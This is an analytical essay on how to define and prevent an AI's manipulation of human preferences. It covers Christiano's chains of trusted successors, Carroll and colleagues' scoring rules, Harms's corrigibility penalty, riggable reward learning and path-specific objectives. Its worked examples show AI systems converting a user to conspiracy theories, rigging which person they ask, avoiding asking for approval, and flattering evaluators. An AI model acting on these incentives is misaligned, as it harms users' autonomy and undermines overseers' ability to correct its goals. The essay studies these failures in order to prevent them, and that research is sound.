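Keeping everyone else out of the deliberation leaves the person alone. One reader imagined being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend a lifetime deciding whether to cure a man of cancer. After ten years, the reader argued, the prisoner might be resentful or mentally ill and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would soon make the place extremely pleasant and create company from copies of themselves, models of other people, or people found in simulated worlds like Earth.

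That deals with the loneliness, but it requires the person to make large decisions before thinking much. Whoever they create first will influence whom they create next. The reader compared the result to a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow large. A person who begins with a copy of a cheerful friend may end up with quite different values from one who begins with twelve moral philosophers. The person might also create an attractive companion, then other pleasures, and never return to the question. Another reader thought that organizing a productive society while keeping one's own values from drifting was far too hard for one person. A third argued that no moral person would create a simulated Earth by brute force, because they would not want to create or observe hellish worlds.

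The 2012 setting therefore protects against steering much better than it protects against the influence of arbitrary choices. No surgeon has to choose which survival figure to mention first, but the person must now choose what to look at first, with nothing around them to suggest an answer.

The strangeness of the setting also influences the person. Christiano acknowledged that anyone who found themselves with an apparently infinite computer would realize they were hypothetical, and said this discovery would change his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people. Dai raised a similar problem, that if the people inside concluded that it is right to put oneself first, they would tell the AI to serve them instead of the living people who built it.

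Christiano never considered the 2012 proposal an adequate solution. He described it as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that was "not terrible", meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously lead to disaster. His later essay *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a smaller process in which a person answers questions with help from a machine that perfectly imitates that same person consulting another such machine, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best precise model of a human's enlightened judgment then available, but still pretty problematic.

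### A chain of trusted people

The 2021 proposal no longer places the person deliberating in an empty room. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, for example whether a diamond is still in its vault or someone has tampered with the camera. An appendix discusses what such an AI could be told to aim for if it answered only plain questions of this kind, such as "Will I have eaten and slept by this time tomorrow?", and not questions like "Will this action make the distant future good?"

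The proposal is that people judge only what they are able to judge, which is whom to trust next. The AI considers many possible futures, each containing people to whom today's person could hand over the decision. Today's person, H₀, asks the AI about them and picks a favorite, usually a version of themselves from the near future. The AI then predicts whom that person would pick, and continues down the chain. If C(h) is the person whom h would most trust to decide,

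H₁ = C(H₀), H₂ = C(H₁), H₃ = C(H₂), and so on.

After many steps, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person would like best.

Suppose Leila's AI must decide whether to sell an orchard she has inherited. Three links are enough to show the method, though a real chain would have far more, mostly a day or so apart.

| Who chooses | Candidates | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Leila today | Herself tomorrow, rested or after a sleepless night | The rested Leila |
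| Leila tomorrow, as the AI predicts her | Herself next year, after a summer at the orchard or a summer without seeing it | The Leila who spent the summer there |
| Leila next year, as the AI predicts her | Herself ten years older, or an aunt who has run an orchard | The aunt |

The AI predicts that the aunt would rate keeping the orchard at 8 out of 10 and selling it at 5, so it keeps the orchard. Leila has made only the first choice herself, and it required no opinion about farming. If next year's Leila had preferred her older self, who might rate selling more highly, the AI might have sold. The conclusion still depends on the route, but Leila and her successors choose it, and nobody has to declare one route correct for everyone.

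Answering a question from Dai, Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. First, an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the abstract 2012 definition, but it would have to be good at predicting people and events in the real world. Second, the person in the 2012 proposal was so unlike anyone real that they might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the new version, the people in the chain live ordinary lives while their AI defends them. Ideally, none of them would suspect that they were hypothetical people whose job was to decide what an AI should want.

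The baseline is now what a person's chosen successors conclude under protection. Influence from friends, books and work is welcome as long as each person in the chain of successors approves of the next and no outsider has engineered the result.

### What approval at each step can miss

A person can approve of each step in a process and still reject the outcome. Suppose Leila gives 10% of her income to charity and would trust a later self who gave half a percentage point less. If every successor feels the same way, the twentieth gives nothing. Each one approved of the next, yet today's Leila might be appalled by the result. The committee that chose option D had the same problem, since every vote was proper but every member preferred C.

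Christiano and colleagues compare the chain to a bucket brigade, in which people pass water along a line and each can spill a little. If each daily handover had a 99.9% chance of preserving what mattered, and nobody repaired mistakes, the chance of preserving it for ten years would be about 3%. They regard this risk as very reasonable and essentially inevitable, because people already become who they are one day at a time. Later people can also notice and correct errors. But an AI that has to act today on a prediction about the end of the chain may commit everyone to the result before anyone has lived through the steps.

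The opposite failure is that nothing changes. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's moral views depend heavily on the status contests they are caught up in, and raises the concern that many people may want to freeze those views against further reflection. A loyal member of a strict political movement would choose an equally loyal successor, who would do the same. Each successor would have their predecessor's full approval, and none would ever correct a mistake in the movement's doctrine.

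The scheme also requires an AI that can reason competently about people and is able to keep them safe and fairly happy while it gathers resources for them. The people must be reasonable and content for AI systems to do little more than the basics until they have worked out what they want.

### Protection without detecting manipulation

Leila can tell whether her future self has eaten tomorrow, but not whether a clever stranger has manipulated that future self. Christiano and colleagues don't expect the AI's plain answers to reveal the manipulation. They rely on successful manipulation being rare among the things that might have happened, since someone has to search for a way to do it.

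Their example is a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants the universe to contain more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing about the process looks wrong. But beforehand the viewer had no preference between this advertisement and many others, and after almost any of the others they would have thought the plan was bad. If 999 of 1,000 possible later selves rate the plan 1 out of 10 and one rates it 10, the average is about 1.01. The AI can therefore discount the one high rating without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that anyone designed it.

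However, averaging protects only against influences that are rare among the alternatives. If every advertisement the viewer might see encourages spending, nearly all the later selves will be keener on shopping, so their average will be too.

Christiano and colleagues give an even harder case. Humans need a particular mixture of gases in their air, and most other mixtures might slowly drive them mad without any observer noticing. An AI that averaged the results of human reflection over every possible atmosphere would then conclude that madness is the proper outcome. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI depart from the average to favor the situation most like those in which humans have always lived. They would not let it favor a situation merely because it would arise by default, since the default may include other people's manipulation.

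Another rule addresses manipulation by the AI itself by requiring that the person who judges a possible future not be the person living in it. Christiano and colleagues take this idea from earlier work on reinforcement learning. In the example of the two flats, if the judge is a tenant who never heard the AI's months of remarks, the duller flat still scores 5 and the brighter one 7, so the AI gains nothing from the remarks. However, the judge may not want the same things as whoever would have to live there.

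Protection from other people's AIs is less certain. A critic asked Christiano to imagine an attacker who tells an AI to talk to him for as long as it takes to make him adopt some ideology and spread it to his friends, without triggering any automatic warning. It is unclear how a protective system would tell this from an ordinary discussion of morality. Averaging might help if the system could work out how his views would have developed in many other conversations. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether an AI could answer such questions about what would have happened, even if it answered plain questions honestly.

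### When people prefer their own world

Dai had further questions about the 2021 version. The chain might lead to someone in a very unlikely future, whom the AI had never needed to understand and so might predict badly. That person would also be busy with their own life. One could get their opinion of today's decision by copying them into a simulation and explaining the situation, but then they would know they were hypothetical, as in the 2012 proposal.

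Christiano answered that the people in the chain should be as similar as possible to those who will really exist, and that each should only have to say what they want their own future to be like. If the AI predicts that it won't be able to provide that future because it gathered too few resources early on, it can "back up" and choose a different action today, and the people need not learn that their future has been discarded.

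Christiano did not think this would fully work. Suppose in one future Leila discovers, after twenty years, that the AI made a terrible decision in its first week. If she complains, the AI will choose a different action now, her life of those twenty years will never happen, and her children will never exist, so she has every reason to say she is satisfied. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible future is their own and favor it for that reason. The AI could then no longer learn from their complaints which early actions to avoid, and it would lose its incentive to acquire resources for them. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the rule that separates the judge from the world being judged.

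People might also later regret something about their own early deliberation, such as reading a book that sent them down the wrong path. Christiano considered this a problem for basically any approach, which seems right. An AI that keeps strangers from tampering with Leila's thoughts still can't guarantee that she will be glad she had them.

### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, argues that no process of this kind can define human values, because we can already describe from outside how it might fail. Social pressure could push the people inside toward a bad consensus, or the ideal conditions could twist them in ways nobody foresaw. They might also choose what he calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but is terrible underneath. If human values were simply whatever the process produced, none of these results could count as a failure. Since we can recognize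 them as failures, we must be judging the process by some other standard.

One reply is that the people inside can think of the same dangers. They could seal off part of their society, watch how it develops and fix what goes wrong, so they could prevent any problem that we can anticipate now. Armstrong calls this an almost fully general way of handing every difficulty to wiser versions of ourselves. But he had thought of some of the problems himself, and idealized people other than him might miss them, or notice only after they themselves had changed. Including many different people would make an oversight less likely, but would also allow more social pressure.

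Another participant asked why anyone should trust people today over their better-informed successors. Armstrong answered that we understand the pressures on us now better than those simulated people would face later, and that we agree more with our own values than with values we might come to hold. He would settle questions about values early and leave the technical ones to the successors.

Armstrong's objection is convincing about the word "definition" but less convincing about whom to trust. He has to rely on his present values to call a later conclusion pernicious, and Carlsmith's point was that those values may be mistaken too. A slaveholder in 1800 could have used the same argument against letting his grandchildren decide. The chain can still be a fallible way of finding out what people value, and Christiano and colleagues claim little more for it, since they say that their definition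 need not be fully precise or even desirable. But giving an AI a fallible procedure as its final goal is dangerous, because the AI would have no reason to avoid the failures that Armstrong can see.

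## What the person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing

Christiano's chain requires an AI to predict a long line of successors. A simpler baseline is what the person would have come to want if the AI had done nothing. This baseline doesn't require a definition of ideal reflection, and it fits the ordinary idea of influence. For example, a salesman has influenced a customer only if the customer would otherwise have thought or acted differently.

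Carroll, Foote and colleagues build this baseline into a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Micah Carroll also co-wrote the paper that proposed four measurable criteria for manipulation.

### Wants that the AI can change

In the usual model of AI training, an AI acts in a series of steps, and a single reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, determines how well it does. Carroll and colleagues give the person many possible reward functions. Let θ be the person's cognitive state, meaning everything that affects how they judge the AI's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Rθ is the reward function of the person in that state. If s is the state of the world and a is the AI's action, the next step follows the probability distribution

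T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

This has the same form as Kanwal and Tran's later formula. Each reward function can also score what the AI does while the person is in some other state. For example, a sober person may have firm views about what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk, and their drunken self may disagree.

A policy, π, is a rule for what the AI does in every situation. The inaction policy, π₀, always does nothing. Over time the person follows a path of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and three definitions compare such paths:

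- Natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over paths when the AI does nothing, P(path | π₀).
- A policy influences the person's wants if it produces a different distribution, so that P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π₀).
- A scoring rule creates an incentive to influence if every policy that achieves the best possible score under it influences the person's wants.

Influence in this sense may be good or bad, and it may be unintended, as when an AI changes someone's tastes as a side effect. The word "every" makes the last definition strict. If even one of the best-scoring policies does not influence the person's wants, the rule creates no incentive to influence them, although the AI might still happen to adopt a policy that influences them.

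### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Each evening, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two Bobs score the AI's choices like this:

| Who judges | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

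Each version of Bob gives these scores regardless of which version is watching. For example, Bob in his natural state wouldn't want the AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he had come to enjoy them.

Suppose Bob begins in his natural state and the AI has ten evenings with him. If it scores each evening by what Bob wants at the time, doing nothing scores 10 per evening, for a total of 100. Showing him conspiracy theories every evening scores −100 on the first evening and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800, so the AI converts him. Conversion needs at least three evenings to score higher than doing nothing. With three, the totals are 100 for conversion and 30 for doing nothing.

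If the AI uses Bob's initial wants throughout, conversion scores −1,000 and the AI leaves him alone. But if it learned his wants when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would show him conspiracy theories every evening and win him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every month might not help, because the converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

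An AI that uses Bob's natural wants scores each evening by what he would have wanted that evening if the AI had done nothing all along. When Bob starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. When he starts as a conspiracy theorist, he would have lost interest after one evening without the AI, so it shows him conspiracy theories on the first evening and then stops. The main advantage of this baseline over initial wants is that it can change as the person naturally would.

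Scoring by current wants has the same problem even if Bob dreads being converted so much that he scores the first evening −1,000 instead of −100. The larger penalty only delays the problem, since conversion then gives the higher total from the thirteenth evening on. Bob could instead make the penalty grow with the number of evenings, but Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could raise his own scores to compensate, and neither would ever have a reason to stop. They also prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change can be higher than the best average available without it, an AI that scores by current wants and plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

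### Eight scoring rules

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for scoring an AI. The last column of the table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Influence it can still reward | When it permits only inaction toward Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Making the person easier to please | With one or two evenings |
| Final | The person at the end | Anything that wins approval by then | Never |
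| Initial | The person at the start | Lock-in, or changes the starting self favors | Always |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI's actions | Changes that this person favors | Always |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with any change from the natural path forbidden | None | Always |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring later steps | Influence that pays at once | Always |
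| Privileged | One state chosen as correct | Whatever that state favors | If the natural Bob is the chosen judge |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Influence that no state considers worse than inaction | Always |

Some of these rules resemble existing practice. A recommender that learns from clicks scores each recommendation by what the user wants at that moment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to the final rule, because people judge an answer after reading it. An AI can therefore gain by flattering them or hiding information. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of the privileged rule. Carroll and colleagues caution that these matches depend on simplifying assumptions.

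Making an AI short-sighted is a simple way to keep it from planning a long campaign to change someone. But a short-sighted recommender chooses clickbait, because clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. Planning further ahead can remove that incentive, which was one reason YouTube explored it. It could also let a recommender learn to increase its long-term reward by getting users addicted.

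An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows a less obvious weakness of the natural-shifts rule. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition and never act on it. An AI could motivate him, but once he was a poet he would hate it, scoring each step of that life at −10. Under the rule, the AI follows the preferences Derek would have had without its influence, so it makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he becomes. People do sometimes choose an ambition over happiness, so this is not plainly wrong, but the rule gives no weight to Derek's own opinion of the life once he is living it.

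Judging by natural wants is therefore different from leaving a person's wants alone. The constrained rule leaves them alone by forbidding any policy that changes their natural path. This would protect Derek, but it would also forbid a tutor from getting a pupil interested in mathematics. Path-specific objectives instead remove the AI's reward for effects it produces by changing the person's wants.

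### Requiring every version of the person to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose the ParetoUD rule as a way to allow good influence without first defining it. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let V(θ, π) be the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give everything that happens under policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, π₀) for every state θ that the person could reach.

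Every version of the person must therefore consider the policy at least as good as inaction. From the policies that pass, the AI picks one that it cannot improve for one version without making it worse for another.

If the AI does nothing for ten evenings, the natural Bob's total is 100 and the converted Bob's is −1,000. Showing Bob conspiracy theories once raises the converted Bob's total to −800 but lowers the natural Bob's to −10. The natural Bob objects, so inaction is the AI's only permitted choice. This resembles the unanimity rule for Nadia's four ways of deliberating, since adding another judge can only make the rule stricter.

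But here the judges include every version of the person that *some* policy could produce. Suppose an AI is persuasive enough to turn Nadia into a fanatic who rejects medicine. It doesn't plan to do this, but because it could, the fanatic can veto reminders to treat her blood pressure. The more persuasive an AI is, the more versions of a person it could create, and the less this rule lets it do. Excluding the fanatic from the judges would solve the problem, but someone would first have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

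The rule can also permit influence that seems wrong. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. Every version of Charlie thinks two units better than one, so the policy passes. But his own score falls from −1 to −5 because he is now worried and still missing his target. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. It arises partly because their model lets each version of a person judge the AI's actions and the state of the world, but not the change from one set of wants to another, so Charlie cannot object to being made anxious as such.

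They accept that inaction will often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that this may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all. That is a fair question for a recommender that makes its money by changing tastes. It is less persuasive for a therapy chatbot, because people come to it hoping to change, and the test would rule out changes they would not want in the state they hope to leave.

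### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues then keep all of Bob's numbers but change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and no nudge at 10. Exercise energizes her, and when energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and no nudge at −100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want to be nudged.

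Many people who would object to converting Bob would be glad to have such a trainer, though others would call it paternalistic, since Diana has asked for peace. But if an AI might meet either of them, no rule that depends only on the numbers can have it leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, because such a rule must treat them alike. An AI that scores by current wants would convert Bob and get Diana off the couch, while one that scores by natural wants would protect Bob and leave Diana where she is.

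One could object that the model treats the cases as identical only because its numbers leave out relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is healthy. Carroll and colleagues reply that in practice nobody could include every morally relevant fact, or learn all of them from the scores people give. The objection still holds for Bob, since a rule that protected people from false beliefs would protect him, but not for Derek, who need not be wrong about anything. Each case may still have a right answer, but a designer cannot find it from people's scores alone.

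### Penalizing every change in values

In 2024 the alignment researcher Max Harms used the inaction baseline more bluntly while trying to define corrigibility. Corrigibility is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it, without manipulating them to avoid correction. Harms didn't know how to separate good changes in people's values from bad ones, so as a stopgap he penalized both. His formula multiplies the AI's score for empowering people by a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely their values match those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. An AI that could double its empowerment score by changing someone's values would gain nothing if the match fell from 1 to 0.5.

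Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the problem is broader, because plain facts can also change what a person wants. If so, the stopgap would penalize an AI for answering ordinary questions.

Harms replied in a comment that he meant only terminal values, the things a person cares about for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. The AI may tell him that a store is closed, which changes his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but added that the distinction is too abstract to help with his own problem of how to give goals to an AI that works like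 a brain.

The reply works for stores and road closures, but the pig case is harder than Harms's example suggests. Suppose someone cares about suffering wherever it occurs and has never thought about farms. If a true story about pigs leads them to give up bacon, they have learned a fact and changed their plans, but their terminal values are the same. The same person could also be described as caring a great deal about people and a little about pigs, and then the story has changed a terminal value. Their behavior before hearing the story may fit both descriptions equally well, so whether the AI deserves a penalty depends on which description someone chose.

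Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's preferences have really changed when only their beliefs have, or when they no longer want the AI to serve breakfast because they have just eaten. But current methods of learning what people want mix preferences with moods and beliefs. Separating out beliefs would also create a risk, because an AI that was free to change beliefs could raise its score by deceiving people. A designer might then score the AI by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct, but that goes well beyond measuring change from what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing.

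Harms discarded his formula in 2025 after finding that its measure of empowerment would reward an AI for ruining the world. He already considered the formula's penalty on changing values inadequate, but that was a separate problem.

### What "nothing" means once people use AI every day

All these rules except real-time, final, initial, myopic and privileged depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. Carroll and colleagues assume that such a course of events exists. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify in practice, and advise extra caution about influence where it is hardest to specify.

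In their own clickbait example, changing what counts as doing nothing reverses what the natural-shifts rule recommends. A news feed has to show something, so they count showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default. They call this choice somewhat arbitrary. With ordinary news as the default, the natural user still trusts the site and would click on clickbait, so the rule recommends clickbait. If clickbait were the default, the natural user would soon be disillusioned and prefer news, so the rule would recommend news after the first step.

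For an assistant, the possible meanings of "doing nothing" are further apart. Suppose Priya, a student, has talked to an assistant most days since she was twelve, and someone wants to know how it has changed her politics. "Doing nothing" could mean that the assistant stays silent when she asks a question. But silence after years of answers would also affect her, and an assistant that could foresee the effect would be choosing it, as Carolyn does with the layout she inherited.

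Doing nothing could also mean that Priya never had this assistant, in which case she would probably have used another company's. If both assistants push their users in the same direction, each appears to have little influence when the other is the baseline, and a regulator who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The remaining possibility is that nobody had such assistants. That removes the shared push, but it also changes Priya's teachers, her friends and the news she reads. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which software agents encouraged selected pairs of people to cooperate, which increased cooperation across a whole network. So an AI can influence someone who never uses it, through other people. They also cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argues that conditions early in life shape people's core values. If that is right, a Priya who grew up without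 AI might differ from the real one in the values the comparison was meant to measure.

Experiments can answer the more modest question of how an assistant changes opinions across a group. Researchers could give an assistant to a random half of the group, withhold it from the rest for a few months, and compare how the two halves' opinions change. Natural reward evolution is a probability distribution, so data about groups are the right kind of evidence for it. But the people without the assistant would still live among people who use one. The results would also describe a typical user over a few months, and could not establish what Priya would have wanted after ten years.

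Even a perfectly known baseline may not deserve protection. Suppose a cult would have recruited Priya if her assistant had done nothing. Under Harms's penalty, an assistant that helped her resist would lose points, because her values would differ from the ones the cult would have given her. When a critic raised this problem, Harms agreed and suggested comparing the AI with a version of itself that pauses for only a minute. Priya's values would hardly change in that minute, so the assistant could help her defend them if she asked.

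The shorter comparison is also much easier to make, since it requires predicting the next minute instead of imagining a different history. But it starts from whatever Priya wants now, including anything the assistant has already taught her to want. As with Leila's shrinking gifts to charity, small daily shifts could add up to a large change that no single comparison reveals. A baseline that begins before Priya had the assistant would count all of that change, but it becomes harder to work out with every year she uses the assistant.

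Kanwal and Tran conclude that systems which structure people's interactions are never neutral, and propose governing how preferences develop instead of trying to leave them untouched. They want people's values to stay coherent and grounded in knowledge. They also want limits on manipulation, support for people's ability to act under uncertainty, and the reflective endorsement described earlier. This approach avoids treating inaction as ideal, but it requires someone to say which changes in a person are good, and avoiding that judgment was the baseline's main attraction.

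## An AI that is indifferent to what the person concludes

Nobody can say exactly what Priya would believe if her assistant had done nothing, but one can still ask why the assistant chose its words. A weather forecaster knows that predicting rain will keep people at home, but doesn't predict it for that reason. Some researchers want an AI to treat people's views the same way. It may change them, and may even foresee the change, but it must not choose its actions to influence where those views end up.

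### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that has to learn its goal from people while already acting on what it has learned. Stuart Armstrong, who objected to Christiano's proposals, led the research. In the paper's example, a child, who stands for the AI, asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the answer. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child scores 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether the child can rig the answer depends on what they know before asking.

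| What the child knows | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
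| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last row, the child learns nothing by asking. Choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career, and the child will ask the mother.

To define these terms, let h be the complete record of what the AI did and observed, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the learning process then assigns to the reward function R. Weighting each candidate by its probability gives an expected goal, e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R. Let k be the record so far and π the AI's policy. The process is unriggable if, for every k, the sum over complete records

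Σₕ P(h | k, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The AI's choices then make no difference to the goal it expects to end up with.

The process is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts about the world. There must be a fixed rule P(R | μ), which gives the probability of each goal in each possible world μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The record then matters only as evidence about which world the AI is in.

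When the parents agree, the answer is already a fact about the world, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. When they answer independently, no fixed rule can match what the child would come to believe from asking each parent. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, so the rule must give banking a probability of 1. A child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so the rule must also give banking a probability of 0.

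Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an AI cannot change which world it is in by looking. The example of the independent parents shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. However, Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same expected goals, and so the same best behavior, if one allows a large enough set of possible worlds. The constructed process may assign strange goals. For the independent parents, it can assign a world where both would say "banker" the goal of one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended.

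Being unriggable also isn't enough to make a process safe. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that its goal will be for its opponent to win. Whether or not it makes the swap, "white wins" has a 50% chance of becoming its goal, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will make the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

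### An action that is worse under every goal

Riggable processes can fail in stranger ways. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and loses one point by asking the mother now, whichever career is right.

| | Score by the banker's goal | Score by the doctor's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher in both columns. But the mother's answer makes banking the goal, for a score of 9, and the father's makes medicine the goal, for a score of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, and gives up a point to do something that is worse by either standard. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an AI that does as well as possible under an unriggable process never makes a choice like this. Any riggable process will lead to such a choice if the designer replaces the candidate goals with suitable others.

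They also trained simple agents in a small grid containing the parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but until it asked, it treated its goal as half banker and half doctor. So it asked neither parent and took the money, which scored 4.9 on that mixed goal and −0.1 on the doctor goal. An assistant that expects its user to say no has the same incentive not to ask.

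Armstrong and colleagues propose fixing in advance which answer counts. If an AI is told to maximize whatever goal someone puts in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. If it is told to maximize the goal that person would have written had nobody switched the AI on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it also brings back the inaction baseline, or some other default that a designer has to choose. In the grid, the default was to ask the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and earned 2.45 instead of the 5.2 it expected. Asking him was wrong only because Armstrong and colleagues had chosen the mother's answer as the correct one.

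The tenant's verdict on the two flats is unriggable only if the AI expects the same verdict from all 40,320 orders of the facts. An AI that knows nothing about how order affects this tenant might meet that condition, as the child does with independent parents. Once the AI can predict the effect, it no longer meets the condition unless the order makes no difference or someone has fixed it beforehand. A more capable AI can therefore make an unriggable process riggable just by learning more about people. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal at the start.

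### Taking away the reward for changing someone's mind

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the AI keep its influence but remove its incentive to use that influence. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by changing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The designer only has to decide that the AI should not use those beliefs as a means to something else, not which beliefs are right.

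Their method starts from a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. A news recommender's choices affect a reader's tastes, which affect how often the reader clicks. The recommender can have an incentive to control the tastes only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through the tastes, to its score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) puts the idea as a question: if the AI could choose its effect on the tastes separately from all its other effects, would that choice matter? It also proves that an AI intentionally causes an outcome only if such a chain passes through that outcome.

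A path-specific objective breaks the chain when it scores the AI. Let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action, and Z(a) the views the person would hold after action a. The ordinary score is

U(a, Z(a)),

and the path-specific score is

U(a, Z(ā)).

The AI still gets credit for the action's other effects. But the calculation uses the views the person would have held after the default, so the AI gains nothing by changing the person's views.

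In the paper's small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, and a short path where someone is standing earns 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would still be standing there after a push, so pushing has no benefit in its calculation and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

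This agent is not trying to influence the person's position, which is different from trying not to influence it. An agent trying not to influence the position would care about it and might guard it. For example, an assistant that tried to keep a user's opinions unchanged might avoid showing the user a surprising article, as it would under Harms's penalty. An assistant that is indifferent to those opinions can provide the article when asked.

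Indifference also means the AI has no reason to undo an accident. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by mistake and then took the short path. They think this flexibility is often what a designer wants. It is less attractive if an AI accidentally turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and then accepts his new tastes as the ones to serve.

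### Harm that nobody aimed at

The researchers also tried the method on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a reward for each click, and users grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. An ordinary system gradually encouraged predictable users and made their tastes even more predictable. Path-specific scoring slowed this change without noticeably reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Tastes drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random, and accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed people the same topic more often.

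Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method is safe only if the delicate part of the world is also stable, meaning that ordinary, unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box that comes apart when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are already influenced from many directions. That is plausible for a committed voter's choice of party, but less so for answers to trolley cases and to the poll questions that showed order effects, which an AI could shift a lot without any motive to do so.

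The side effects may also all shift a person's views in the same direction. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a case in which the most interesting content for someone with a particular outlook would also radicalize them. A recommender optimized only for what interests that person today would then radicalize them as reliably as one designed to do so.

This method also needs a baseline, since someone must specify the default action ā. But this baseline is easier to choose than a neutral one, because it need not be what the person ought to think. Any choice that doesn't depend on the AI's action removes the incentive to change the person's views. The designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how views usually develop, or freeze the views. The choice still affects how well the AI serves people. Freezing Priya's views at the age of twelve would remove any reward for changing them, but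 her assistant would keep serving the views she held at twelve. The other options require a forecast of how her views would develop, and experiments generally can't establish these path-specific effects over more than one step, although a simulation can.

It would help if outsiders could check whether an AI is indifferent. *Optimisation in manipulating humans* suggests changing the AI's goal slightly and seeing whether people end up with different values. If they do, the AI is probably steering them. The same essay describes a case this test would miss. An AI might turn people into yes-men, which would be useful to it under many different goals. People would then end up with much the same values whichever of those goals the AI had.

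### The objection from teaching

Suppose a pupil would score 40 on a test without help, 45 after a muddled explanation from an AI tutor and 80 after a clear one. If the designer treats all the pupil's beliefs as delicate, a path-specific score gives both explanations 40. The tutor then has no reason to prefer the clear explanation, or to notice that the pupil is lost and try again.

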